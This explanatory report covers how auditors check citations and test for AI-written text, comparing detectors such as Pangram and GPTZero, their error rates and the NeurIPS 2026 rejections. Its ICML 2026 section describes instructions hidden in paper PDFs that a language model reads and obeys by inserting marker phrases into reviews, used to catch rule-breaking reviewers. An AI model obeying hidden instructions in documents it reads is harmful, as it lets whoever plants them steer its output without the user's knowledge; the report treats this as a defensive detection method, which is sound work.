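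Liu and colleagues tested eight language models on 1,453 citations, each paired with a passage from the cited work. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision with the share of cases found and has a maximum of 100. All eight models scored about 90 or higher at separating correct citations from incorrect ones, but they did much worse at naming what was wrong, averaging 54 when they could reason before answering.

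The models scored 92 to 99 on recognising passages that contained no support, but only 28 to 53 on claims broader than the evidence and 19 to 43 on partly supported claims, of which the test had just 25. The models also tended to correct a wrong name in their reasoning before judging the citation, and so missed the error. People found the categories difficult too. Two researchers labelling the errors agreed with a kappa of 0.63 on the larger of two samples.

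Liu and colleagues made the task easier than a real audit by giving the models the relevant passage, which an auditor has to find. Most of the citations came from machine learning, and the researchers created the errors deliberately, so the mix of errors may differ from what careless writers produce.

*ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a set of AI agents that write and check papers, reports better results in a small test. The developers changed some citations to point to the wrong paper and stretched some claims beyond their evidence. In each of three runs, the citation checker caught every altered citation and raised no false alarms. A second checker caught every stretched claim but wrongly flagged two others. These results are promising, but the developers planted the errors knowing what their software was meant to find.

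Language models agreed with experts less often on AI-written research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers picked out the claims most central to each report and checked them against the cited sources. A language model agreed with them 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim and 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. Many of the disagreements involved one tool, Elicit, whose claims the researchers often found confusing. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 81% on the first question and 75% on the second.

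Two models can also produce quite different totals from the same evidence. In *OpenBioRQ*, one model flagged 15.9% of the real citations as not supporting their claims, about 50% more than the other model, which flagged 10.6%. Both models were given only titles and abstracts, so the full text of some flagged papers may contain the supporting evidence.

Paywalls cause the same problem for an outside auditor, whose software may have access only to the abstract. If the full text is unavailable, the correct verdict is "not checked". In a long document, a program that searches by passage may find the claim and miss a qualification forty pages later. Technical sources are easier to check when the questions are fixed in advance. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight set questions about papers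 on weather modelling with 86 to 98% accuracy.

Support checkers have one advantage over existence checkers in that they look for a more common fault. Suppose a support checker catches 90% of serious misrepresentations and wrongly flags 10% of sound citations. If 8% of citations are seriously wrong, as in medicine, about 44% of its flags will be correct. If 0.14% of references were fabricated, only about 1% of the flags from an existence checker with the same error rates would be correct. But each flag from a support checker takes longer to review, because a person has to read the source.

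### Claims that neither check can reach

EY Canada's report also contains four detailed case studies that name neither the organisation nor a source, so there is nothing to check them against. In one, attackers break into more than 350,000 accounts at a "flagship international airline based in Europe" and redeem 23 million miles. KPMG had named the organisations in its disputed case studies, so they could at least reply.

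An auditor could still search news archives and regulators' records for the airline, since a breach that forced it to reset every customer's password should have left some trace. If nothing turned up, the story would look doubtful, but EY might have had a good reason to hide the name, usually client confidentiality. EY said the report was unconnected to client work, which makes that reason less likely, although its staff could have drawn on earlier projects.

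Invented interviews and survey results are just as hard for outside auditors to expose, but arithmetic sometimes helps. Suppose the rural schools report states that 37% of 40 head teachers saw attendance improve. Fourteen of 40 is 35%, and 15 of 40 is 37.5%, which rounds to 38%. No whole number of head teachers gives 37%, so either some did not answer or the figure is wrong. This test misses any invented figure that is arithmetically possible, such as 35%.

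To go further, the auditor needs material that firms rarely publish:

| Type of claim | What an outsider can test | What the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Whether any named interviewees confirm that they took part | Dated notes or recordings, and contact details for a sample of interviewees |
| Survey results | Whether the percentages are possible for that number of people | The questionnaire and each person's answers |
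| Calculations | Whether the published numbers add up | The spreadsheet or code, with the original data |
| Anonymous case studies | Whether public records show a matching event | The organisation's name, in confidence, and someone there to ask |

Files alone may not be enough, because a language model can write a convincing interview transcript in seconds. Calling five of the 40 head teachers would be a better test than reading all 40 transcripts. A client can write the right to make these calls into the contract before the work begins, but a journalist who reads the published report would need the firm to agree.

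## Testing whether a text was written by AI

An auditor who can't see a firm's notes or drafts can still examine the wording of its documents. AI-text detectors do this automatically, and the best ones now rarely flag ordinary prose that a person wrote. But their results are easy to misread, because a score can represent any of several quantities and many professional documents are written by people and AI together.

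### How detectors work

The oldest method measures how predictable the wording is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "The committee will publish its", for example, "report" is likely and "trombone" is not. A detector can run a finished passage through a model, note the probability of each word the writer used, and combine these into a measure called perplexity:

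perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n words, each calculated from the words before it. If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their perplexity is about 2.8. If the last word instead has a probability of 0.01, perplexity rises to about 6.3. Models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests machine text. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability of the words varies across the passage. Epoch AI, a research group that has tested several detectors, says GPTZero relies on both.

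People write predictably too, especially in formal genres. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. Four detectors that use simple word statistics flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts as AI-written. Park and colleagues kept the default settings, so these four might have done better with cut-offs suited to academic prose. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities that different models assign to the same words, flagged almost none.

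Other detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort texts. One of the best known comes from the company Pangram Labs. Its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes pairing each human text with a machine-written counterpart, or "synthetic mirror". Without such pairs, a classifier trained on human restaurant reviews and machine-written essays might only learn to tell reviews from essays.

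Pangram then trains the classifier repeatedly on its own mistakes:

1. Train it on a small set of paired texts.
2. Run it on a large pool of other human texts.
3. Take a random sample of the texts it wrongly flags, and generate a machine-written counterpart for each.
4. Add these pairs to the training set, retrain and repeat.

The new pairs cover the human writing that most resembles machine writing, which is where the classifier needs the most training. Pangram kept about four million texts out of this process to measure the false positive rate fairly. The rate fell across different kinds of writing, even for email, which the company had deliberately left out of the training.

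General-purpose language models can now detect AI-written text without special training. *Frontier models need only one text*, which has a Pangram employee among its authors, gave models a document and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one. Some general-purpose models are also cheaper than Pangram. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

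Language models can also give reasons and quote the passages that led to their verdict, while trained detectors usually return only a label and a score. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) contrasts trained detectors with plagiarism detectors, whose users can check the evidence. But a language model's reasons may be bad. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a date mentioned in a text as evidence that the text must predate language models. On human texts that AI had rewritten, its accuracy was 35% when it used this argument, compared with 80% overall.

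### Scoring a long document in pieces

A consulting report is too long for most classifiers to process at once. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Pangram that divides such a document into overlapping windows of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) and scores each one. Where a score is uncertain, or neighbouring windows disagree, it scores smaller windows to find the boundary. It then applies the scores to individual sentences, groups neighbouring sentences with similar scores, and removes outliers. The result is accurate only to about 75 words, so it can't show which sentence in a paragraph came from a machine.

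A detector's result for a passage can depend on the text around it. In July 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, reported that Pangram had labelled a 300-word section of one of his essays 100% AI-written. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram labelled it 100% human. It reported high confidence both times. DeBoer says he wrote all of it without AI. The removal of outliers may explain the difference, since one suspicious section in a long human essay looks like an outlier.

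*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) gives an example of the opposite problem. Pangram 4.1 rated a 2024 article 93% human, although it contained many passages openly attributed to ChatGPT. Some of these passages were in segments that Pangram labelled human with high confidence. In other trials, sentences were labelled differently when only the surrounding text had changed. These are a few selected cases, so they don't give an error rate, but they are a reason to distrust verdicts on short extracts.

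Testing a report in many separate windows of text raises the chance of a false flag. If a detector wrongly flags one window in 1,000 and a report has 50 windows, the chance of at least one false flag is about 5% (1 − 0.999^50), assuming errors are independent. If an auditor publishes only the flagged window, readers can't see that the other 49 passed.

### What a score means

A score of 80% does not necessarily mean that there is an 80% chance that AI wrote the text. GPTZero does estimate probabilities, one each for "human", "AI" and "mixed", and reports the most likely category. Pangram's score measures something else, the extent of AI assistance. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, give these bands:

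| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Human |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Lightly AI-assisted |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Moderately AI-assisted |
| 0.75 and above | AI |

A percentage for a whole document may be a third quantity, the share of its windows with any label other than "human". *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used Pangram to calculate this share for books. If 10 of a book's 100 windows were lightly assisted and the rest human, the book would score 10%, although AI might have written none of it from scratch. The "72% AI-generated" in GPTZero's press release about EY's report is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity it is.

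Two documents can also get the same score in different ways. *MixDetect* (2026) defines the overall amount of AI editing as its scope multiplied by its intensity, so heavy editing (0.8) of a quarter of a report scores 0.2, as does light editing (0.2) of the whole report. A machine may have largely written one chapter of the first report, while someone may have run a grammar tool over all of the second.

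Scores from different companies' detectors aren't comparable. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the cut-off that best separated human from AI restaurant reviews was 0.95 for GPTZero, 0.33 for Originality.ai and 0.002 for Pangram. At these cut-offs, a review that scored 0.5 would count as human with GPTZero and as AI with the other two.

### Early failures and the Epoch AI test

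AI detectors earned a poor reputation in their first years. OpenAI released one and soon withdrew it because it was inaccurate, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. A widely cited 2023 paper tested 14 tools and found them "neither accurate nor reliable", Indicator reports. These results are weak evidence about the leading detectors of 2026, although inaccurate ones are still available. In a test by the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, some tools recognised every human text and others got every one wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*.

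Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 well-known authors, with a third each from blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then wrote 594 passages, half from plain requests such as "Write a short story about a lost dog" and half from requests to imitate one of the authors.

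| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations missed: blogs | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |
| Imitations missed: fiction | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
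| Imitations missed: scientific writing | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Originality.ai's false positive rate was 4% overall, but 10% for fiction and about 1% for the other two genres. Sixteen of its 19 false positives were fiction. All three detectors caught almost all the plainly prompted text but missed about a quarter of the scientific imitations, which are closer to consulting reports than short stories are. A "human" verdict on a technical document is therefore weaker evidence than the row for plain prompts suggests.

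Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts on AI passages as misses. If it had counted them as correct detections, the miss rate for imitations would have been 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. Neither detector labeled any human passage "mixed".

#### What no false positives can prove

Finding no false positives among 495 passages is consistent with a true false positive rate anywhere from zero to roughly six in 1,000. If the rate is p and the passages are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^495, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.6%.

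Even that limit is probably too low, because Epoch AI took five passages from each author. If false alarms depend on an author's style, a detector that correctly classifies one of an author's passages as human-written is likely to do the same for the other four, so the extra passages add little evidence. In the extreme case, where all five get the same verdict, the test has only 99 independent observations and the limit rises to about 3%. The correct limit is probably between these two figures.

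An auditor looking for a rare problem needs a much tighter limit on the false positive rate. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran Pangram on 32,516 financial analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024 and flagged 105 of them, or 0.3%, as containing AI-generated content. If Pangram's false positive rate were 0.3%, it would flag about that many reports even if people had written them all. At a rate of 0.01%, only about three of the 105 would be false alarms.

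Larger tests suggest that Pangram's rate is closer to the lower figure. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, before AI text was expected, and Pangram flagged two. That puts the upper limit of the rate at about 0.03%. The company itself reports one error per 24,000 human-written documents, according to The Decoder.

None of these tests used consulting reports, which contain a lot of the material that detectors handle badly. Masrour and colleagues warn that detectors are more likely to produce false positives on bullet points, instructions, reference sections, templated writing and dense equations. They also recommend removing headers and footers, and submitting plain text or a Word file instead of a PDF where possible.

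Preparing a text before testing it can change the result. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, researchers removed headers, essay questions and stray formatting from about 37,000 essays before testing them. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of which went from AI to another verdict. Unusual material can also cause a detector to miss AI-written text. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 caught only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDFs.

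### Choosing the false positive rate first

Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, used a larger set of texts than Epoch AI did, but older detectors and models. They took 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including novels, news articles, blogs, résumés and reviews. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The detectors were Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model.

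Each detector was first given the cut-off that best separated human from AI text in each genre. The table shows each detector's worst results across the genres.

| | Highest false positive rate | Highest false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.75% | 2% |
| Originality.ai | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 7% |
| RoBERTa | 78% | 51% |

These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-offs using the same passages on which they measured the errors. The choice of cut-off can make a large difference. On text by Claude Opus 4, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of passages in every genre with the tuned cut-offs, but 37% overall with a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

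Lowering the cut-off catches more AI text but also flags more human writing. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose that an institution start with a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept. Suppose an auditor of consulting reports sets the cap at 0.5%. The auditor runs each detector on 1,000 reports that firms published before language models were in common use, and sets the detector's cut-off so that it flags no more than five. The auditor then compares how much AI text each detector catches at that cut-off.

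In the Chicago test, only Pangram met a 0.5% cap on the share of human passages wrongly flagged and still caught nearly all the AI text. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.71% of human passages at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, evidently because its scores were bunched near 0 and 1.

Checking a cap on the false positive rate also requires a large enough test. The strictest cap that Jabarian and Imas tried was 0.01%, or one in 10,000. But with 1,992 human passages, a single false positive is a rate of 0.05%, so a detector could meet this cap only by flagging none of them. Even then, its true rate could be as high as about 0.15%.

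Very short passages are also a problem for detectors. Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words as AI-written, and GPTZero flagged 3.3%. An auditor can't rely on a detector to tell whether AI wrote a single footnote.

### Non-native English writers

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The detectors misclassified more than half of the essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The TOEFL essays that all seven misclassified had unusually low perplexity, meaning their wording was easy for a language model to predict. Someone with a limited vocabulary tends to choose common words, which these detectors treated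 as a sign of AI.

The finding is still widely quoted, but it concerns 91 essays and detectors that are now obsolete. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flags none of the 91. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a company can train its detector on essays that have been public for years. Also, finding no false positives in 91 essays is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 3%.

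*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* provides better evidence. It used applications to an American master's programme in public policy, including essays from before ChatGPT. It found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. GPTZero wrongly gave its high-confidence "AI" label to at least one essay from 0.8% of pre-ChatGPT applicants, and Pangram wrongly gave its "AI" label to at least one essay from 0.3%. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI raised the error rates sharply.

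These applicants probably wrote better English than many non-native professionals, since they were applying to a competitive programme. Only 1,580 of the 7,462 applicants reported a language test score, and some of those applied after ChatGPT's release. The study could have missed a small difference between groups, but not one as large as the difference reported in 2023.

Park and colleagues obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers, along with professionally edited versions, from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. Both versions of each manuscript had the same author and content, so any difference in score had to come from the wording. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the effect of editing depended on the detector. Editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

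The study included no commercial detectors and no native speakers' manuscripts for comparison, so it can't show whether Pangram or GPTZero treats the two groups differently. It does show that some free detectors are unusable on this kind of writing. Auditors should at least tell an accused author which detector and version they used.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that Pangram 4 caught only 71% of AI-written text in languages other than English. An auditor who used the same detector on English and Arabic reports could wrongly conclude that the Arabic ones contained less AI writing.

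### Edited, translated and co-written text

Consultants may write a report and have a chatbot improve the style, or take an outline from a chatbot and write every sentence themselves. *Frontier models need only one text* judges ideas and prose separately. It counts any human-written text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, including the most lightly edited set, in which the model had typically changed only 2% of the words.

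Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only after more extensive changes. Emi and colleagues classify corrected grammar, updated phrasing and translation as light assistance, and substantial rewriting or added detail as moderate assistance. A person's text can still count as fully AI-generated if a model has rewritten enough of it.

If a consultant writes a report in Danish and a language model translates it, all the English wording comes from the model, but the research, argument and structure are the consultant's. This is light assistance under Pangram's definitions, whereas the tests in *Frontier models need only one text* would count it as AI prose. Each label is correct under its own definition, so more accurate software would not remove the disagreement.

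Pangram trained its system to recognise degrees of editing by having three language models edit human texts with 303 different instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive". The company had the original texts, so it could measure how much the models had changed them. An auditor usually has only the final version, so the detector has to estimate the amount of editing without the original.

Testing for AI use is difficult partly because AI-edited text lacks the consistent style of text that a model writes from scratch, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026). Some words are much more common in AI-edited text, such as "notably", which appears 27 times as often as in human text. But many people also write "notably", so finding it in one report doesn't prove that AI was used.

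*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) measured how detectors respond to editing. The researchers had a language model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts, then ran Pangram and GPTZero on both versions.

| | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% flagged | 0% flagged |
| Same abstracts after AI editing | 64% | 38% |
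| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Same abstracts after AI editing | 80% | 49% |

Karr and colleagues describe the flags on edited abstracts as a false positive risk because many institutions allow this kind of help. However, they told the model to rewrite the prose, not just correct the grammar. A flag on such an abstract is therefore correct if the test is meant to detect whether a model changed the wording, but not if it is meant to detect whether a model did the author's thinking.

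The flags on the unedited recent abstracts are harder to interpret, because nobody knows which abstracts were written with AI assistance. Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology, but none of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science. Unless scholars in those fields have changed how they write, AI assistance is a more likely explanation for most of the recent flags than poor accuracy on humanities texts.

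Models can also try to judge where the ideas in a text came from. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Claude Fable 5.2 was about 97% accurate at this across combinations of human and AI work. The hardest cases were stories people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. On these, the accuracy of the six leading closed models ranged from 30% to 98%. A consulting report may be even harder to judge, since its ideas can come from clients, earlier reports and several members of staff.

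An auditor can get a more useful answer by asking whether a specific rule was broken. If a client's contract bans AI drafting but allows AI translation, a finding of light AI assistance doesn't show a breach. The same finding is relevant, though not proof, if the contract bans all use of language models.

### Why an AI verdict does not show that the content is false

Even a correct detector result would not show whether cash payments raised attendance by 12 percent, as the rural schools report claims. A language model can accurately summarise a real study, and a person can misrepresent one, as medical researchers did long before chatbots existed.

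Detectors judge a text's wording, which hardly changes when a fact does. *Frontier models need only one text* tested this, in effect, by changing every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026. Many of the statements must have become false, but each of the three leading models tested changed at most four of its 190 verdicts on who wrote the prose, about as many as when the researchers reran the same prompt.

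A detector can still help an auditor decide where to look. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in research fields that seemed to use language models more heavily, so AI-written reports may well contain more fabricated references. With 300 reports and time to check 30, an auditor could start with those a detector flagged and add a few unflagged ones for comparison. The auditor would then use the existence and support checks to determine whether references exist and claims are accurate, whoever wrote the report.

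## From detector score to penalty, and the risk of false accusation

Some institutions reject papers, cancel contracts or discipline students partly because of a detector score, instead of using the score only to choose which documents to check. An unusually well-documented example is the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2026, which takes papers that argue for a view about AI research instead of reporting new results. The track's chairs rejected 178 of 969 submissions with no ordinary right of appeal, and required proof that another 123 had followed the rules on AI.

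### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

The policy allowed authors to use AI in their research, but people had to write the paper. In the text itself, authors could use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". They also had to declare how they had used it.

In their published explanation, the NeurIPS chairs (2026) argued that AI-written arguments are often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, which leaves reviewers to do the checking that the authors skipped. An author could verify every line and use AI only to rephrase their own ideas, but readers can't tell this from the finished paper. The chairs thought too many submissions broke the rule for them to rely on declarations.

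The chairs tested the papers with Pangram, splitting the text into its default windows of 250 to 350 words. A paper's score was the percentage of its windows that Pangram flagged as AI-generated, so a paper could score 100% even if AI hadn't written every word. For comparison, they tested papers from other NeurIPS tracks and from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

| Papers | Number | Scored 50% or more | Scored 90% or more | Scored 100% |
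|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| The same papers, in windows of about 100 words | 971 | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2022 (before ChatGPT) | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

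The chairs tried the shorter windows because a few AI-written sentences might be enough to flag a long one. The shorter windows cut the number of papers scoring at least 90% from about 415 to about 123. Some of the other 290 or so may have had only a little AI text in each long window. But Pangram also misses more AI text in short windows. All ten papers that ChatGPT wrote for the test scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven reached 90% with the shorter ones. The drop therefore doesn't show how many of the 290 had complied with the policy.

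#### The thresholds

The chairs combined the scores with other evidence as follows.

| Outcome | Score | Other evidence required | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, no ordinary appeal | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected, no ordinary appeal | 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo-authored papers, at least one of them above this threshold, or an author had another rejected submission | 79 |
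| Rejected, no ordinary appeal | 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or made no declaration | 22 |
| Rejected unless the authors proved compliance | 80% to just under 90% | None | 123 |

These scores must come from the shorter windows, because the default windows would have put about 415 papers over the 90% threshold. The chairs were also fairly lenient. They imposed no penalty on about 300 papers that scored between 50% and 80%, because their authors had declared some use of AI.

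The other evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who submits several solo papers may be mass-producing them with a chatbot, or may just write quickly. A second rejected paper adds little evidence if the same person's writing style caused both flags. The rule could also count against co-authors who did not work on the other paper.

The third rule can treat an honest author who used no AI more harshly than one who declared some use. Suppose Pangram wrongly gives two papers a score of 60%. One author used no AI and said so, while the other declared some permitted copy-editing. The chairs would reject the first paper without appeal and let the second through. The rule is safe only if Pangram almost never gives such a high score to text written without AI.

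#### What the tests can show

The chairs have reasonable evidence on that point, since none of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022 reached 50%. As with Epoch AI's test, the true rate could still be higher, up to about 1.9%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance (0.981^159) that none of the 159 papers reached 50%. Even then, only about 18 of the 969 submissions would be untouched human papers with scores of 50% or more, compared with the roughly 600 submissions that scored that high. AI had probably changed the wording of nearly all of those 600. One weakness is that the chairs reported this control only for the default windows, not for the shorter ones they used to set penalties.

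But the policy didn't ban AI. Authors who followed it include people who had a chatbot correct their grammar, and papers from 2022 can't show how often Pangram flags those. Let e be the share of compliant authors who used permitted editing, f₀ the false positive rate for untouched text and f₁ the rate for text with permitted edits. The false positive rate for all compliant authors is then:

f = (1 − e)f₀ + e f₁

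Suppose 600 authors complied and half of them used AI for copy-editing. If f₀ is 0.1% and f₁ is 5%, the conference would wrongly accuse about 15 authors, nearly all of whom had used AI as the policy allowed. An estimate based on f₀ alone would predict fewer than one.

To test whether Pangram would flag permitted editing, the chairs took one 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 change it in several ways. They considered proofreading and light copy-editing clearly permissible, and heavier line editing, reorganisation and translation borderline. Pangram flagged none of the clearly permissible versions but flagged clearly banned ones, such as a passage generated from a one-sentence plan.

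Finding no errors in ten passages is consistent with an error rate of up to 26%, because at that rate there is still about a 5% chance (0.74^10) of finding none. Testing several kinds of editing adds less evidence than it seems to, because every test used the same ten passages and the same model.

A paper is rejected only if most of its windows are flagged, so an occasional false flag would not get it rejected. The danger is that an author's style and editing instructions together set off the detector on page after page. Ten passages from ten different papers are unlikely to reveal this problem.

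By contrast, when Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of old abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them. If the chairs' heavier edits had carried the same risk, the chance that Pangram would flag none of the ten would have been about 1 in 27,000, so the two tests must have differed in some important way, such as how much the model rewrote or what counted as a flag. An author who asked a chatbot to "improve" each paragraph might have been in either situation.

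#### Appeals and objections

The 123 groups of authors had until 15 June 2026 to send the chairs a version of their paper with its editing history. They had to mark the last version before AI editing, the version just after the heaviest AI editing, and the one they submitted. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence if it was well justified.

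Authors who had written in an online editor and used AI late in the process could do this fairly easily. It would be harder for someone who had worked offline and overwritten old drafts. Someone who had used no AI would have no AI-edited version to mark. Under the policy, as the chairs reproduce it, authors had to declare their AI use but did not have to keep drafts. The team that made the accusations also judged the replies.

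The chairs do not appear to have published the results of the appeals. The number of authors who cleared themselves would give a minimum for how many of the 123 had been wrongly suspected.

Some critics object to relying on detectors at all. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) criticises Pangram for publishing case studies that report only false positives or only false negatives. In one, Pangram claims no false positives in 25,996 student essays. Bender finds this suspicious because perfect scores often come from a faulty test. Her objection applies more to publishers who accept Pangram's figures without checking them than to the NeurIPS chairs, who tested the detector on papers they chose themselves.

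Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, proposes rejecting such papers for their quality instead, which doesn't require proving who wrote them. But someone has to read each paper first, and the chairs wanted to spare reviewers that work. Munger, a journal editor, received three largely or substantially AI-generated manuscripts to review in two months. The journals required authors to disclose AI use, but in each case the disclosure was missing or incomplete, and the journals' editors did nothing about it.

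### Marks planted in advance at ICML 2026

ICML, another leading machine learning conference, rejected even more papers in 2026 over AI use, but it didn't use an AI-text detector. It caught reviewers, who had each agreed to one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as grammar checkers, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. ICML didn't assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B.

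*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. In each paper's PDF they hid an instruction that a person wouldn't see but a language model would read. The instruction was to include in the review two phrases that the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the form, both phrases would usually be there.

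The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 people. A person checked each review, in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden instruction. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had been reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them.

#### Why the chance of a false match can be calculated

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. It works because the organisers choose the phrases by lottery, and a reviewer who writes without AI has no way of knowing the result. Suppose such a review happens to contain k of the N phrases on the list. The chance that both of the phrases drawn for that paper are among them is:

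k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If N is 170,000 and k is 10, this is about 1 in 320 million. A reviewer with unusual habits may use more of the phrases, but the organisers can count them and include that number in the calculation. Adding up the chances for every review gives an upper limit on the probability of any false match. Agarwal and colleagues put this probability at 0.0001 for all the reviews written under the ban.

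A chance match is less likely when there are more possible marks. In one of their simpler versions, Rao and colleagues had the model begin its review with one of 1,200 ordinary openings, such as "This paper addresses the key problem". If 10,000 people each happened to begin with one of these openings, about eight would match the model's by chance.

An AI-text detector's error rate can't be calculated in the same way. It is estimated by testing the detector on past writing, and the estimate applies to new writers only if they resemble those whose work was tested. The rate is also an average, so a person who naturally writes like a language model may be flagged every time, whereas the ICML lottery makes a new random draw for each of that person's papers.

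ICML's evidence also fitted its rule better than NeurIPS's did. ICML's reviewers had agreed not to use language models, so a review broke the rule whether a model had written all of it or half. The NeurIPS chairs had to decide how much AI use was acceptable.

The marks miss many cases. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The method was public for almost the entire review period, so a careful cheat could have removed the marks. The penalty also hurt co-authors of the rejected papers, who may not have known how a colleague wrote a review.

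An auditor who receives a finished consulting report is too late to plant marks that would reveal AI use. A client that bans AI could put such marks in the documents it gives the consultants, but this would catch only those who give the documents to a chatbot and paste its output into the report.

### Authors who lost book deals

In book publishing, an accusation can end a deal without any formal finding. Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas, lost a deal for two crime novels in July 2026. According to KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026), an editor had accused him of using AI to write parts of his book. Falade denied that AI had produced the work and cited time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages.

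According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), Falade's agent, Marc Gerald, said the agency could no longer substantiate what Falade had told it. The agency also indicated that parts of his account had changed. These may be good reasons for an agent to stop representing someone, but they don't establish who wrote the novel, and Gerald did not claim that AI had written it.

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens had more drafts to show, but her deals are also being undone, reportedly including one for two books in Germany. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe, withdrew her first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, in November 2026. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) traces the decision to a British publisher's Pangram scan. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in the subject.

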